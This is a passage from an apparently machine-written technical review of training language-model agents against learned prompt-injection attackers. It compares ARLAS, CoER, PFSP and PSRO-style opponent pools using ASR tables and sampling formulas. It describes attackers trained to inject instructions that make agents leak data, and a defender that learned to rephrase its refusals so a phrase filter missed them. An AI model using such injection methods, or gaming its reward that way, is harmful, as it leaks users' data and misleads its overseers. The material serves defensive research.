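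Drawing one attacker for the whole group would avoid the problem, but at iteration 15 the newest attacker would then appear on only eight or nine of the 128 tasks, compared with about 86 when attackers are drawn separately. Some noise would also remain, because the same attacker writes a different injection each time. Larger groups would help too. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that they reduce both the bias and the variance of the estimated advantages, but that training time and memory limit group size. The problem does not arise when ARLAS trains its attacker, because the attacker always faces the latest defender.

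### Results on web tasks

Wang and colleagues tested both models on BrowserGym tasks left out of training, and averaged the results over three training runs with different random seeds. They paired defenders from five stages (the original model, the warm-up model and iterations 5, 10 and 15) with attackers from the same stages, and published the results as heat maps.

For Gemma, later defenders leaked less and finished more tasks against any given attacker. Old attacks did not appear to become effective again, although a defence lost and recovered between two saved stages would not show up. Later attackers also did better against any given defender. When attacker and defender came from the same stage, the ASR rose over training, so the attacker was improving faster than the defender.

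The results for Qwen are less encouraging. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with standard errors of two points or less.

| Attacker | Original defender | Warm-up | Iteration 5 | Iteration 10 | Iteration 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Warm-up | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Iteration 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Iteration 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Iteration 15 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 17 |

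Averaged over the five attackers, the original defender leaks in 7.2% of episodes and the final one in 7.4%. The old attackers didn't become more effective again, but the defender barely improved against them. Against the newest attacker, the final defender did worse than the model that had received no training. Wang and colleagues point out that Qwen's attack success rate was low to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

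The reward may be part of the explanation. Against the last attacker, Qwen's task success rose from 30% to 38% over training, while its leaks rose from 12% to 17%. The defender's reward depends only on task success, so its average rose from −0.40 to −0.24 even as more data leaked. A model that fails less often also has more chances to fill in the wrong form. With three runs, neither change is certain, but both are consistent with a reward that ignores leaks. The small share of episodes with the newest attacker could also have contributed.

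### The ablation without past attackers

To test what the archive added, Wang and colleagues trained another version of ARLAS on Gemma in which the latest defender trained only against the latest attacker. They compared the final models from this version, the full method and several other methods by pairing every attacker with every defender. One of the other methods, ART, trains the defender against a frozen attacker that revises its failed attempts with the help of a critic model. The full method produced the safest defender against every attacker. The defender trained without past attackers did about as well as ART's. It was safer than the original model but clearly less safe than the full method's defender.

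This is the paper's best evidence for the archive, but it doesn't show that the archive worked by preventing forgetting, because the two versions also ended up with very different attackers. The full method's attacker succeeded in 55% of episodes against the original Gemma model, while the attacker trained without the archive succeeded in only 11%. The full method's defender may be safer because it kept practising against old attacks, or because it trained against a much stronger attacker. A better defender could also have pushed the attacker to improve, in which case the archive would have helped indirectly.

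Training a fresh defender against only the strong final attacker, for the same number of episodes, could separate these explanations. If the fresh defender matched the full method, training against the earlier attackers would matter little. Heat maps by stage for training without the archive would also help, but Wang and colleagues published them only for the full method. Their paper therefore doesn't establish that training without the archive cycled, which is the problem the archive was meant to prevent.

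They also measured the diversity of the stored attacks by converting each injection into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distance between pairs. This average rose as attacks from later checkpoints joined the pool, so the pool wasn't just accumulating copies of one attack. However, injections can differ in wording and still rely on the same tactic.

### AgentDojo and the tie with SPAG

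The second test was on AgentDojo, whose tasks and attacks were not used in training. The table gives Gemma's results as percentages.

| Training | ASR | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.3 | 24.4 |
| ARLAS | 5.4 | 25.8 |
| SPAG | 5.4 | 26.2 |
| ART | 6.5 | 25.7 |
| ARLAS without past attackers | 6.6 | 23.5 |
| Tasks only, no attacker | 8.0 | 21.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that training against a population of attackers is critical to robustness and generalisation, because neither ART nor the version without past attackers lowered the ASR. That is hard to accept as stated, since SPAG, an earlier method that improves a model's reasoning through adversarial text games, reached the same ASR as ARLAS without keeping a population. SPAG's task success was slightly higher, but the difference was well within the error.

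The tie doesn't show that the archive is useless, because SPAG and ARLAS differ in more than their choice of opponents. ARLAS also had the safer defender on the BrowserGym tasks. Comparing ARLAS with its own ablation is the fairer test of the archive, and the ASR was 5.4% with the archive, down from 6.6% without it.

Still, these differences are small. In a thousand attacked episodes, ARLAS would stop nine more attacks than the original model and twelve more than its ablation. The reported standard errors for those ASRs are only 0.1 percentage points, but they measure variation between three training runs on the same test cases, not how much the ranking would change with a different set of attacks. The standard errors on task success are mostly a point or more, so several of the gaps in that column could be chance. For Qwen, the ASR went from 1.6% to 1.4%, and both figures are too close to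 zero for the change to be much evidence about the method.

AgentDojo also doesn't measure forgetting, because its attacks don't come from the archive. A defender that had lost its defence against the third attacker, for example, could score as well as one that had kept it.

### How far back to sample

Research on games has compared ways of sampling opponents more directly. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated wrestlers to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. Some had a humanoid body and others a four-legged body called an ant. Each learner drew its opponents evenly from a window that covered the whole history, its latest half, its latest fifth or only the latest version. The four kinds of learner then fought each other at many points in training, over 800 bouts per pairing. The table gives the average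 rates in per cent, with draws making up the rest.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 25 | 53 | 34 | 41 |
| Latest fifth | 40 | 40 | 36 | 42 |
| Latest half | 63 | 17 | 36 | 41 |
| Whole history | 35 | 54 | 50 | 32 |

Training against only the latest opponent gave the fewest wins for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best range of past opponents to sample from differed between the two. For the humanoid, sampling from the whole history was hardly better than using only the latest opponent. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing, whereas an untrained ant is still a fair opponent in a small ring.

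Because of the warm-up, ARLAS doesn't start with an attacker as weak as a humanoid wrestler that can't stand. But Qwen's warm-up attacker succeeded in only 3% of episodes against the original defender, so its strength may have been closer to that of the humanoid's early opponents than the ant's. Sampling only from the latest eight of fifteen attackers would raise the newest one's share from 137 episodes to 256.

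A shorter window can leave an agent weak against older opponents. Hernandez and colleagues trained agents on repeated rock-paper-scissors in which players remembered the last three rounds. An agent that sampled from the latest half of its history tended to beat opponents inside that window and lose to those just outside it. The agent that sampled from its whole history came closest to steady progress, beating most of its earlier versions, although it met the earliest ones too often. When the researchers corrected that bias by favouring recent opponents, the agent began to cycle. The detailed results come from single runs, which the researchers describe as typical of many.

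The two sets of results are compatible. An early strategy in rock-paper-scissors never becomes obsolete, because something always loses to it, while a humanoid that falls over is not a useful opponent. Old prompt injections could be of either kind. Some are too clumsy to fool any later defender, and others would work again as soon as the defender stopped checking for them.

Newer experiments have also had mixed results. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play simulated badminton and found that progress levelled off when the opponents were mostly recent. Drawing 70% of opponents from across the history delayed the plateau in a comparison over five seeds. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) found that agents learned a four-player card game slightly better against their current selves than against old checkpoints. They won 43.5%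 of games against the strongest rule-based opponent after training against their current selves, and 40.6% after training against old checkpoints. A gap of that size over 1,000 games and one seed could be luck, but a second learning algorithm gave the same order against all three test opponents.

Patwa attributes the loss to time spent on mistakes that the agent had already learned to exploit, and expects old opponents to be more useful in longer runs. ARLAS ran for only fifteen iterations, so the same loss of training time could matter there. A developer can tell which old attackers are worth the time from how often each one still succeeds in the defender's recent episodes.

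## Weighting past opponents by their results

Prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) sets how often the defender trains against each saved attacker based on that attacker's success rate. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game. Sampling past players evenly had wasted many games on old ones that the learner beat almost every time.

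### From success rates to sampling weights

If the learner beats saved opponent *i* at rate *w*ᵢ, PFSP draws that opponent with probability

*f*(*w*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *f*(*w*ⱼ),

where *f* is a weighting function. AlphaStar's default is *f*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)ᵖ, with *p* above zero. For a defender, *w* can be the resistance rate, which is the share of episodes in which the attack fails. Then 1 − *w* is the attacker's ASR, and with *p* = 2 an attacker's weight is its ASR squared. The table applies this to three invented attackers and the 2,048 episodes of an ARLAS iteration.

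| Saved attacker | Resistance rate | Weight | Share of training | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.7% | 15 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.09 | 26% | 538 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.25 | 73% | 1,495 |

Sampling evenly would give each of them about 683 episodes. The difference is larger in the earlier example of fifteen attackers, where the newest succeeds half the time and the others 5% of the time. There, weighting raises the newest attacker's share from 137 episodes to about 1,800.

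Vinyals and colleagues explain that sampling past opponents evenly trains for the best average result, while their weighting approximates training for the worst case. The worst case is the better target for security because a real attacker can keep using whichever attack works.

However, a high value of *p* can bring cycling back. Suppose the archive holds tactics A, B and C from the earlier grid, and the current defender is dA. With *p* = 2, B gets 79% of the training, C 20% and A 1%. Against that mixture, the specialist dB has an ASR of 0.24 and the broad defender dAll has 0.15, so training favours dAll. With *p* = 4, B gets 94%. The ASR of dB is then 0.141, slightly lower than dAll's, and the defender again moves from one specialist to the next.

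The default weighting can also waste time on attackers that are far too strong. If an attacker succeeds 99% of the time, all 16 episodes will end in a leak in about 85% of groups, and a defender rewarded only for resisting would learn nothing from those groups. AlphaStar therefore has a second weighting, *w*(1 − *w*), for agents that are struggling. It is highest for opponents that the learner beats half the time, and it equals the variance of a result scored as 0 or 1. Under this weighting, the three attackers in the table would get 9%, 41% and 49% of the training.

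### Measuring attackers that have stopped working

The first attacker in the table now makes up only 0.7% of training, which is reasonable only while the defender still resists it. If the defender forgets that defence and the rate at which it resists the attacker falls from 0.95 to 0.40, the attacker's share should rise to 51%, but it will stay at 0.7% until the program updates the recorded rate.

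Fifteen episodes would probably be enough to reveal such a large change. An attacker with no recorded successes is a bigger problem. Its weight is zero, so it gets no episodes, and without separate tests its record can never change. An attacker that succeeds 5% of the time has a 46% chance of failing fifteen times in a row and ending up with such a record.

AlphaStar avoids this by running separate evaluation games throughout training. Other projects use safeguards that need less computation. *FootsiesGym* (2026), which trains agents for a fighting game, plays evaluation games whenever it saves a checkpoint and averages the results with earlier ones. Averaging steadies the estimates but delays the response to sudden forgetting. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses the last 32 games against each opponent,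 plus a prior equivalent to one win and one loss. A perfect record then counts as about 97%, so the weight never reaches zero. It also spreads 10% of the sampling evenly across opponents. With fifteen attackers, that would guarantee each one about 14 episodes in 2,048.

A developer also has to decide what counts as beating an attacker. A StarCraft game has a winner, but an attacked agent can resist the injection and still fail its task. Suppose the defender can finish only 60% of its tasks, whether or not anyone attacks. If *w* were the safe completion rate, the three attackers would have rates of 0.57, 0.42 and 0.30, and their shares of the training would be 18%, 33% and 48%. The first attacker would get nearly a fifth because the tasks are hard. Using the resistance rate as *w* avoids this, but a defender that refuses everything would get a perfect score. It makes sense to choose opponents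 by resistance and reward the defender for safe completion.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar's main agents play 35% of their games against current agents and 50% against opponents that PFSP picks from all past players. The other 15% are against past players they can no longer beat and "main exploiters", which train to find weaknesses in the current main agents. When an exploiter beats all the main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the program saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting weights. Other exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole league of saved players. In prompt injection, the equivalent of a main exploiter would be a new attacker trained from the warm-up model against the latest defender. Restarting from that model would make the attacker less likely to repeat the previous attacker's tactic.

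After 44 days of training, the league had produced almost 900 players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. AlphaStar also learned from human games, so the ranking doesn't show how much PFSP contributed. A smaller experiment, on one map and one match-up, gives better evidence, because it compared PFSP with other ways of choosing opponents. PFSP produced stronger and less exploitable agents than sampling opponents evenly. Agents trained only against their current selves had a high rating but forgot more, judging by their lowest win rate against past versions.

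Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players of one StarCraft race, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about 3 million cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. In StarCraft, at least, agents trained against a wide range of opponents can largely avoid the cycles that specialists form.

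PFSP may bring little benefit in short runs. *Syllabus* (2024) compared it with even sampling and ordinary self-play in a simple shooting game and found no difference. But the run saved only a few opponents and the test opponent played at random, so the comparison would probably have missed any forgetting.

### Solving the payoff table

PFSP looks only at the current learner's results against each saved opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as one of several rules for turning a table of win rates into training weights. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), described earlier, can use the whole table instead. With *a*ᵢⱼ again for the ASR of attacker *i* against defender *j*, the solver finds attacker weights *x*ᵢ and the largest number *v* for which

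Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ ≥ *v* for every defender *j*,

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1. This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly for tables of this size. A matching program gives the defender's weights.

Ma and colleagues applied this approach to language models, but their attackers tried to get harmful answers from a chat model, not to inject instructions. Each dialogue has three rounds. The first prompt comes from a human-made dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. A toxicity model trained on human judgements scores each answer above zero if it is harmful and below zero if it is safe. The attacker's reward is this score plus a bonus for diversity, and the defender's reward is the negative of the attacker's.

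All the models were versions of StableLM with 3 billion parameters. The attacker first learned from hostile dialogues, so that it could play its role before reinforcement learning began. Each iteration then had four steps:

1. Train a new attacker from that starting model against saved defenders, drawn according to their current weights. This took about 20,000 dialogues.
2. Train a new defender in the same way against the saved attackers.
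3. Let the new models play the saved ones to fill in the missing cells of the payoff table.
4. Solve the table for new weights, using code adapted from OpenSpiel, an open-source library for research on games.

The diversity bonus was meant to stop attackers from repeating themselves. In earlier work with a fixed defender, 55% of an attacker's questions had been about stealing and 23% about killing. The new attacker π therefore maximises

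*U*(π) + τ Σᵢ Σⱼ *D*(ζᵢ, ζⱼ),

where *U* is its expected score against the defender mixture and ζᵢ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of attacker *i*'s messages. *D* measures the distance between two such lists, and the sums include the new attacker. The constant τ sets the size of the bonus. The convergence proof requires τ to shrink to zero, because otherwise an attacker could keep giving up success for novelty.

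### What Ma and colleagues found

Over the run, the ASR on the human-made prompts fell from 52% to 1%. In the later rounds, when the trained attackers wrote the prompts, the ASR settled at about 10%. The attackers also improved, as the last one raised the ASR against the untrained defender from 40% to 70%.

Ma and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender against fixed opponents, then tested them against models from the PSRO run. Positive toxicity scores favour the attacker.

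| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against the fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From the PSRO run | Trained against the fixed attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against the fixed defender | From the PSRO run | −6.90 |

Both models did well against the opponent they had trained on and lost to the new one. This is good evidence against training on a single frozen opponent. But the study didn't compare its weights with even sampling over the same saved models, so it doesn't show that solving the table gave better results than even sampling would have.

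The attacks also carried over to larger models. Against the 7-billion-parameter OpenChat 3.5, the attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded in 56% of third rounds, compared with 19% for the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Against Llama 2 70B, the figures were 13% and 3%. Both models are now old, and the scores are only of historical interest.

The trained defenders' low ASR is partly due to refusals. The toxicity model rewarded refusing, and the defender learned to open its replies by saying it was an AI language model. When the researchers tried to filter out refusals with a list of phrases, the defender refused in other words. They added a training term to preserve its ability to follow instructions, but the game contains no user task for the defender to complete.

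To estimate how close the run had come to equilibrium, Ma and colleagues measured the combined exploitability of the two sides' mixtures. It fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 toxicity points over 15 iterations. According to their appendix, they calculated it after filling in the payoff table, which suggests that the best responses came from the saved models. If so, the figure leaves out every attack that training hadn't found, like tactic C in the earlier double oracle example. Bighashdel and colleagues discuss the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for such a result, meaning that no one has found a better response with the resources available.

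The evidence that the game has a "spinning top" structure is also indirect. The spread of payoffs rose and then fell during training, but it could have fallen because the defenders had begun to win nearly every matchup. Counting cycles in the payoff table, as AlphaStar's developers did, would test this more directly.

### The cost of measuring every pair

A table of *k* attackers by *k* defenders has *k*² cells. Adding one checkpoint per side requires

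(*k* + 1)² − *k*² = 2*k* + 1

new measurements. At *k* = 15 that is 31 cells, or 6,200 runs with 200 test cases per cell. An ARLAS iteration uses 2,048 training episodes, so measuring the new pairs would take three times as many runs as the training itself. The cost matters less when each new model gets more training. With 20,000 dialogues per side, as in the study by Ma and colleagues, 6,200 runs would add about 15%.

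PFSP takes much less compute because it needs only the current defender's results against each attacker, most of which come from ordinary training episodes. But its rates go out of date as the defender changes, while a cell for two frozen models stays valid as long as the tasks and tools stay the same.

### How noise misleads the solver

With 200 cases, an ASR of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If fifteen attackers all have a true ASR of 10% against some defender, the highest measured rate will typically be around 14%. A solver that looks for the strongest attackers will therefore tend to pick those whose measured ASR is high by chance.

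Even a small error can remove an attacker from training. Suppose the true rates are as follows.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

At equilibrium, each side uses its two models equally often. Suppose attacker 2 succeeds against defender 1 in only 18 of 200 cases instead of the expected 28. The measured rate is 0.09, so attacker 1 appears better against both defenders. The solver then gives attacker 2 no weight, so the next defender never trains against it.

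With 200 independent cases per cell, noise would make the solver put all the weight on one attacker about 30% of the time in this example. With 2,000 cases, this would almost never happen, but measuring 31 cells would take 62,000 runs. Using the same test cases for every pair should help, since unusually easy tasks would then affect all the cells similarly.

PFSP reacts less sharply to the same error. When defender 1 is the learner and *p* = 2, attacker 2's share falls from 66% to 45%, so it stays in training. PSRO can also soften its weights with the minimum shares described earlier. Bighashdel and colleagues review solvers that mix the equilibrium with even sampling or stop before reaching the table's exact equilibrium. Stopping early is sensible when the differences between cells are smaller than the errors in the cells.

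Adding cases doesn't correct a judge's errors. Ma and colleagues trained one toxicity model on 30,000 examples and another on 300,000. The model trained on the smaller dataset overfit, and using it as the judge made training less stable and the resulting models more repetitive. Searching tool calls for planted personal data is less prone to this kind of error, though it can miss a leak that the agent has reworded.

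### Double oracle in earlier security work

Researchers had already combined double oracle with learned attackers in computer security. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, studied security teams that receive more alerts than they can investigate. If a team always checks alerts in the same order, an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts the team rarely reaches. The team therefore needs a randomised policy for choosing which alerts to investigate.

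In their model, the attacker sees all the uninvestigated alerts and knows the defender's policy, but not which alerts the defender will investigate in the current round. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response for each side, and double oracle combines the saved policies into a mixture. Tong and colleagues tested the method on fraud detection and network intrusion detection. They report that it beat the alternatives under their assumptions about the attacker, and in nearly all the cases where they relaxed some of those assumptions.

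Double oracle suits alert prioritisation better than prompt injection. In alert prioritisation, the attacker chooses from a fixed list of attack types, whereas an injection can be almost any text. Randomising is also clearly useful when a team can't check every alert, but it may be unnecessary against injections if a single agent can resist every tactic.

Searches of the preprint literature found no work from 2025 or 2026 that applies PSRO, double oracle or AlphaStar-style league training to prompt injection. The closest methods use parts of the idea. Zhang and colleagues weight a small pool of saved opponents by fitness scores, and Yang and colleagues build a new population of attacks in every round. For harmful chat, Wen and colleagues and *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) both use equilibrium theory to argue that a defender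 would be safe once training converges, but they train against current opponents and don't solve a payoff table of saved ones.

PSRO doesn't have to train new weights for each strategy. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes each new strategy as a program, and in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) the strategies are prompts. Neither paper deals with prompt injection, but an archive of attacker prompts for one frozen model would take little space and be easy to extend, though filling in the payoff table would still take as many runs.

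## Running a small pool of past attackers and past defenders

In *CoER*, Zhang and colleagues keep only a few past players in use for each role and rank them by the rewards they earn in ordinary training, so they don't have to fill in a payoff table. Unlike ARLAS, *CoER* also trains the attacker against past defenders.

Both models start from Qwen3.5-9B. Before co-training, the attacker learns to imitate 3,995 successful attacks that larger models made on the untrained defender, while the defender gets no preparation. A supervised stage after co-training changes the defender a great deal, so the results below exclude that stage.

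### Who plays whom

A quarter of the 12,705 training tasks contain no attack, and only the defender learns from them. For the rest, the program draws one of four pairings.

| Attacker | Defender | Share of attacked episodes | Model that learns | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both | Pressure on the latest defence |
| Past | Current | 25% | Defender | Practice against earlier tactics |
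| Current | Past | 25% | Attacker | Practice against other habits of tool use |
| Fixed template | Current | 10% | Defender | Practice against standard attacks |

The current defender plays in 75% of attacked episodes. It faces the current attacker in 53% of those, a past attacker in 33% and a template in 13%. These shares stay fixed throughout training, whereas in ARLAS the newest attacker's share had fallen to 7% by iteration 15. The current attacker plays in 65% of attacked episodes and faces a past defender in 38% of those.

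The shares overstate the real amount of practice. In one logged training run, only about 64% of the episodes with a learned attacker took the defender to a place where the attacker could write. The other episodes count towards the shares, but the attacker learns nothing from them and the defender gets no practice at resisting.

*CoER* may also avoid some of the noise that mixed opponents can cause in ARLAS. It trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network, called the critic, predicts the reward from the model's input so far. PPO compares the actual reward with this prediction rather than with rewards from other episodes on the same task. The critic's input doesn't identify the opponent, but its prediction can fall once a strong injection appears on the page. PPO was also faster. When Zhang and colleagues trained a defender on templates alone, GRPO took seven to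 eight times as long per step on the same GPUs.

### What past defenders are for

An attacker that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. When Yang and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds as the defender improved. When they froze the defender, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. At a 3.2% success rate, about 59% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no successes, and a method that compares attempts within a group would discard those groups. Against a past defender that still fails 30% of the time, almost every group would contain some successes.

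Older defenders can be much easier to attack. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models.

In *CoER*, though, the attacker had plenty of successes throughout the run. In episodes where they got to write, learned attackers succeeded 29% of the time in the first quarter of the log and 40% in the last. The current attacker's success rate was only 5.5 percentage points higher against past defenders than against the current one in the first third of the run, and 4.3 points higher in the last third. So the past defenders weren't much easier to attack, and any benefit from keeping them probably came from their variety, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for keeping them. Their attacker may write several times within a task, and a past defender reacts differently to a failed first attempt, so the attacker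 practices revising its next injection for more than one kind of response.

Training against past defenders also rewards the attacker for outdated exploits, so Wang and colleagues left them out. *CoER* runs 40% of its episodes between current models, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

Variety among defenders might also keep the attacker from settling on a few tactics. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found this narrowing in co-training with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful answers from a chat model. After 24 attacker updates in each of three runs, the attacks written for a given request differed from one another in meaning only 61–63% as much as the untrained attacker's did, while their success rate had risen sharply. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several possible causes,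 including the defender's adaptation and the attacker's reward for success. Past defenders might help with the first. If the reward alone is enough to narrow the attacks, an attacker could still settle on one tactic that beats every defender in the pool.

### How a checkpoint gets a slot

Each role has four slots for past players. The program saves a checkpoint every 10 updates of that role's weights and may change which checkpoints are loaded every 20 updates.

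A new checkpoint stays in a probation slot until it has at least 32 scored episodes in each of seven task suites (groups of tasks such as banking, travel or shopping), for a total of at least 224. Until a suite reaches 32, the program assigns an episode in that suite to the new checkpoint with probability 0.75 and otherwise draws from all the loaded slots. If that draw is uniform, the new checkpoint gets 0.75 + 0.25/4, or 81%, of the episodes set aside for past players. The three established attackers share the remaining 19%, which is less than 5% of all attacked episodes. The defender may therefore spend much of its time with "past" attackers playing a fairly recent one.

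After probation, a checkpoint keeps or loses its place based on its fitness. The program averages up to 200 of the checkpoint's most recent rewards in each of the seven suites, and fitness is the mean of those averages. For this calculation, an attacker's reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A past defender's reward is the one described earlier (+1, −0.2 or −1), but the program counts only episodes in which the defender received an injection.

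The weight of checkpoint *i* is its fitness *S*ᵢ minus the lowest fitness among the eligible candidates, plus 0.01:

*w*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ − min *S* + 0.01.

The program fills the slots one at a time, drawing checkpoints with probabilities proportional to these weights and never picking the same one twice. The table shows the calculation for five invented attackers. The last column is for three open slots, with the fourth on probation.

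| Fitness | Weight | Chance of being drawn first | Chance of getting a slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 30% | 86% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 23% | 79% |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 9% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% | 7% |

The program also discards the less fit half of the candidates when there are at least twice as many candidates as open slots. If a sixth attacker with a fitness of 0.22 joined these five, only those with 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22 would remain. They would fill all three slots, so the weights would have no effect.

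### Which attackers the rule can drop

An attacker's fitness is low when the defender resists it well, so the selection rule treats a tactic that will never work again the same as one that the defender resists only because it has just trained on it.

In the earlier grid of three tactics, suppose the current defender is dA, which tactic A beats 10% of the time, B 80% and C 40%. The weights are then 0.01 for A, 0.71 for B and 0.31 for C, so A has a 1% chance of being drawn first. Three open slots would still hold all three tactics. But checkpoints saved ten updates apart are often alike, and if two versions of the B attacker are in the pool along with C, A will usually be left out.

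Once attacker A has no slot, its recorded fitness can't change. Zero weights cause the same problem in prioritised fictitious self-play. If A stayed loaded and the defender forgot how to resist it, the record would show the change, but slowly. Suppose the record for one suite holds the latest 200 episodes, with a success rate of 5%, and A's true success rate jumps to 40%. After 50 more episodes, the recorded average will have risen only to about 14%.

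Averaging over suites also penalizes specialists. An attacker that succeeds in 70% of banking episodes and never in other suites has a fitness of 0.10, the same as one that succeeds 10% of the time in every suite, though the banking attacker is surely more dangerous to a bank.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest attacker isn't always the best one to train a defender against. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected successful injections with two methods of training attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, and trained defenders on each collection. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once, and RL-Hammer broke only 33.39%. After reinforcement learning, the highest success rate among three unseen attacks was 47.5% against the defender trained on PISmith's attacks and 27.5% against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

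PISmith's collection also gave the weaker defender in two of the other three settings, but the test used only 40 task pairs, and the gap in all three settings was one or two cases. Only the eight-case gap in the first setting is large enough to take seriously, and it is a little under two standard errors if the results are independent.

He et al. suspect that both attackers reused a few tactics across many tasks. To check, they had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, then catalogued the recurring tactics. They scored how well the catalogue explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. For both methods, the score levelled off or declined after the first part of training, although the number of successful injections kept growing. Their own attacker earns an extra reward for successes that the catalogue doesn't explain, and on Qwen3-4B its score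 reached about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for RL-Hammer. They keep old entries when they rebuild the catalogue so that the attacker can't earn the reward again by returning to an earlier tactic.

A pool manager could use a similar measure and favour checkpoints whose tactics the others lack. A simpler safeguard would be to reserve one slot for an attacker drawn at random from all saved checkpoints. If that slot got a quarter of the past-attacker episodes, it would account for about 6% of attacked episodes. Early attackers may be more useful in the pool than their success rates suggest. In two of Tava's three runs, attacks became 41% and 66% more varied during the first few updates, before becoming less varied.

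### The cost of keeping past players loaded

Co-training in *CoER* uses 56 GPUs. Sixteen train the weights, eight for each role. The other 40 generate episodes, with 16 for the current defender and eight each for the current attacker, the past attackers and the past defenders. Past players use 16 GPUs in total, or two per slot, which is 29% of the 56. Disk space is a minor concern, since each checkpoint takes about 18 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

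Dropping the pool wouldn't free all 16 GPUs, because every adaptive episode needs an attacker and a defender to generate text, whether they are current or past versions. The pool also reduces how much training the current models get. Without past players, 90 of every 100 attacked episodes train both models and the 10 with templates train only the defender, so the two models together get 190 episodes of training. With the pool, the defender trains on 75 episodes and the attacker on 65, for a total of 140, which is about a quarter less training for the same amount of computing.

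Changing a role's loaded checkpoints also interrupts play against its past models. The program stops sending them new episodes, lets running episodes finish, and pairs the current attacker with the current defender until the new weights are ready.

### The ablation without past players

To find out what the pool contributed, Zhang and colleagues compared the full pool with three other versions, one with no past players, one with only past attackers and one with only past defenders. All four versions used templates in 10% of attacked episodes. The version without past players used current pairings in the other 90%. The other three used current pairings in 40% and past players in 50%, which the full pool split equally between attackers and defenders.

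The next table gives results on 1,187 attacked test cases. The last column is the success rate of each version's own attacker against untrained Qwen3.5-9B, counting only the cases in which the attacker had a chance to write.

| Past players in training | ASR | Safe completion | Attacker's success against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.48% (338 cases) | 51.73% (614) | 57.40% |
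| Attackers only | 27.97% (332) | 52.15% (619) | 58.20% |
| Defenders only | 27.55% (327) | 52.65% (625) | 63.10% |
| Both | 26.37% (313) | 54.09% (642) | 65.65% |

The ranking of the defenders favors two-sided pools, but the differences are small. Training against past attackers alone, the classic remedy for forgetting, prevented a net six successful attacks out of 338, while training with both past attackers and past defenders prevented 25.

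Nearly all of those 25 came from long tasks. Zhang and colleagues sorted the cases by how many tool calls the untrained model made when there was no attack. In tasks with eight or more calls, the ASR was 45.45% without past players and 39.74% with both kinds, a difference of 22 cases. In tasks with four to seven calls, the ASR was the same with and without them. Long tasks give an attacker more chances to revise its injections, so practice against a better-adapting attacker could help most there. But the gap in long tasks is only 1.6 standard errors, and it's easy to find such a pattern by dividing the results after the fact.

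The attackers differ more. Training against past defenders alone raised the attacker's success against the untrained model by 5.7 points, and using both past attackers and past defenders raised it by 8.3. If nearly all 1,187 cases count, these gaps are about three and four standard errors. But against the defender from the two-sided run, the attacker's success rose only from 27.40% with no past players to 29.78% with both kinds. Most of the improvement was against the untrained model, a weak defender, which is partly what Wang and colleagues warned about.

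The four versions also gave the models different amounts of practice, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. With past defenders only, the current defender appeared in half of the attacked episodes but ended up slightly safer than the defender trained without past players, which appeared in all of them. This fits the idea that a pool helps mainly by producing a stronger attacker, which the ARLAS ablation also did not rule out. With past attackers only, the current attacker learned from 40% of attacked episodes instead of 90%. That might have reduced the pressure on its defender, although the attacker's final success rate was no lower.

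### How much of the gap could be chance

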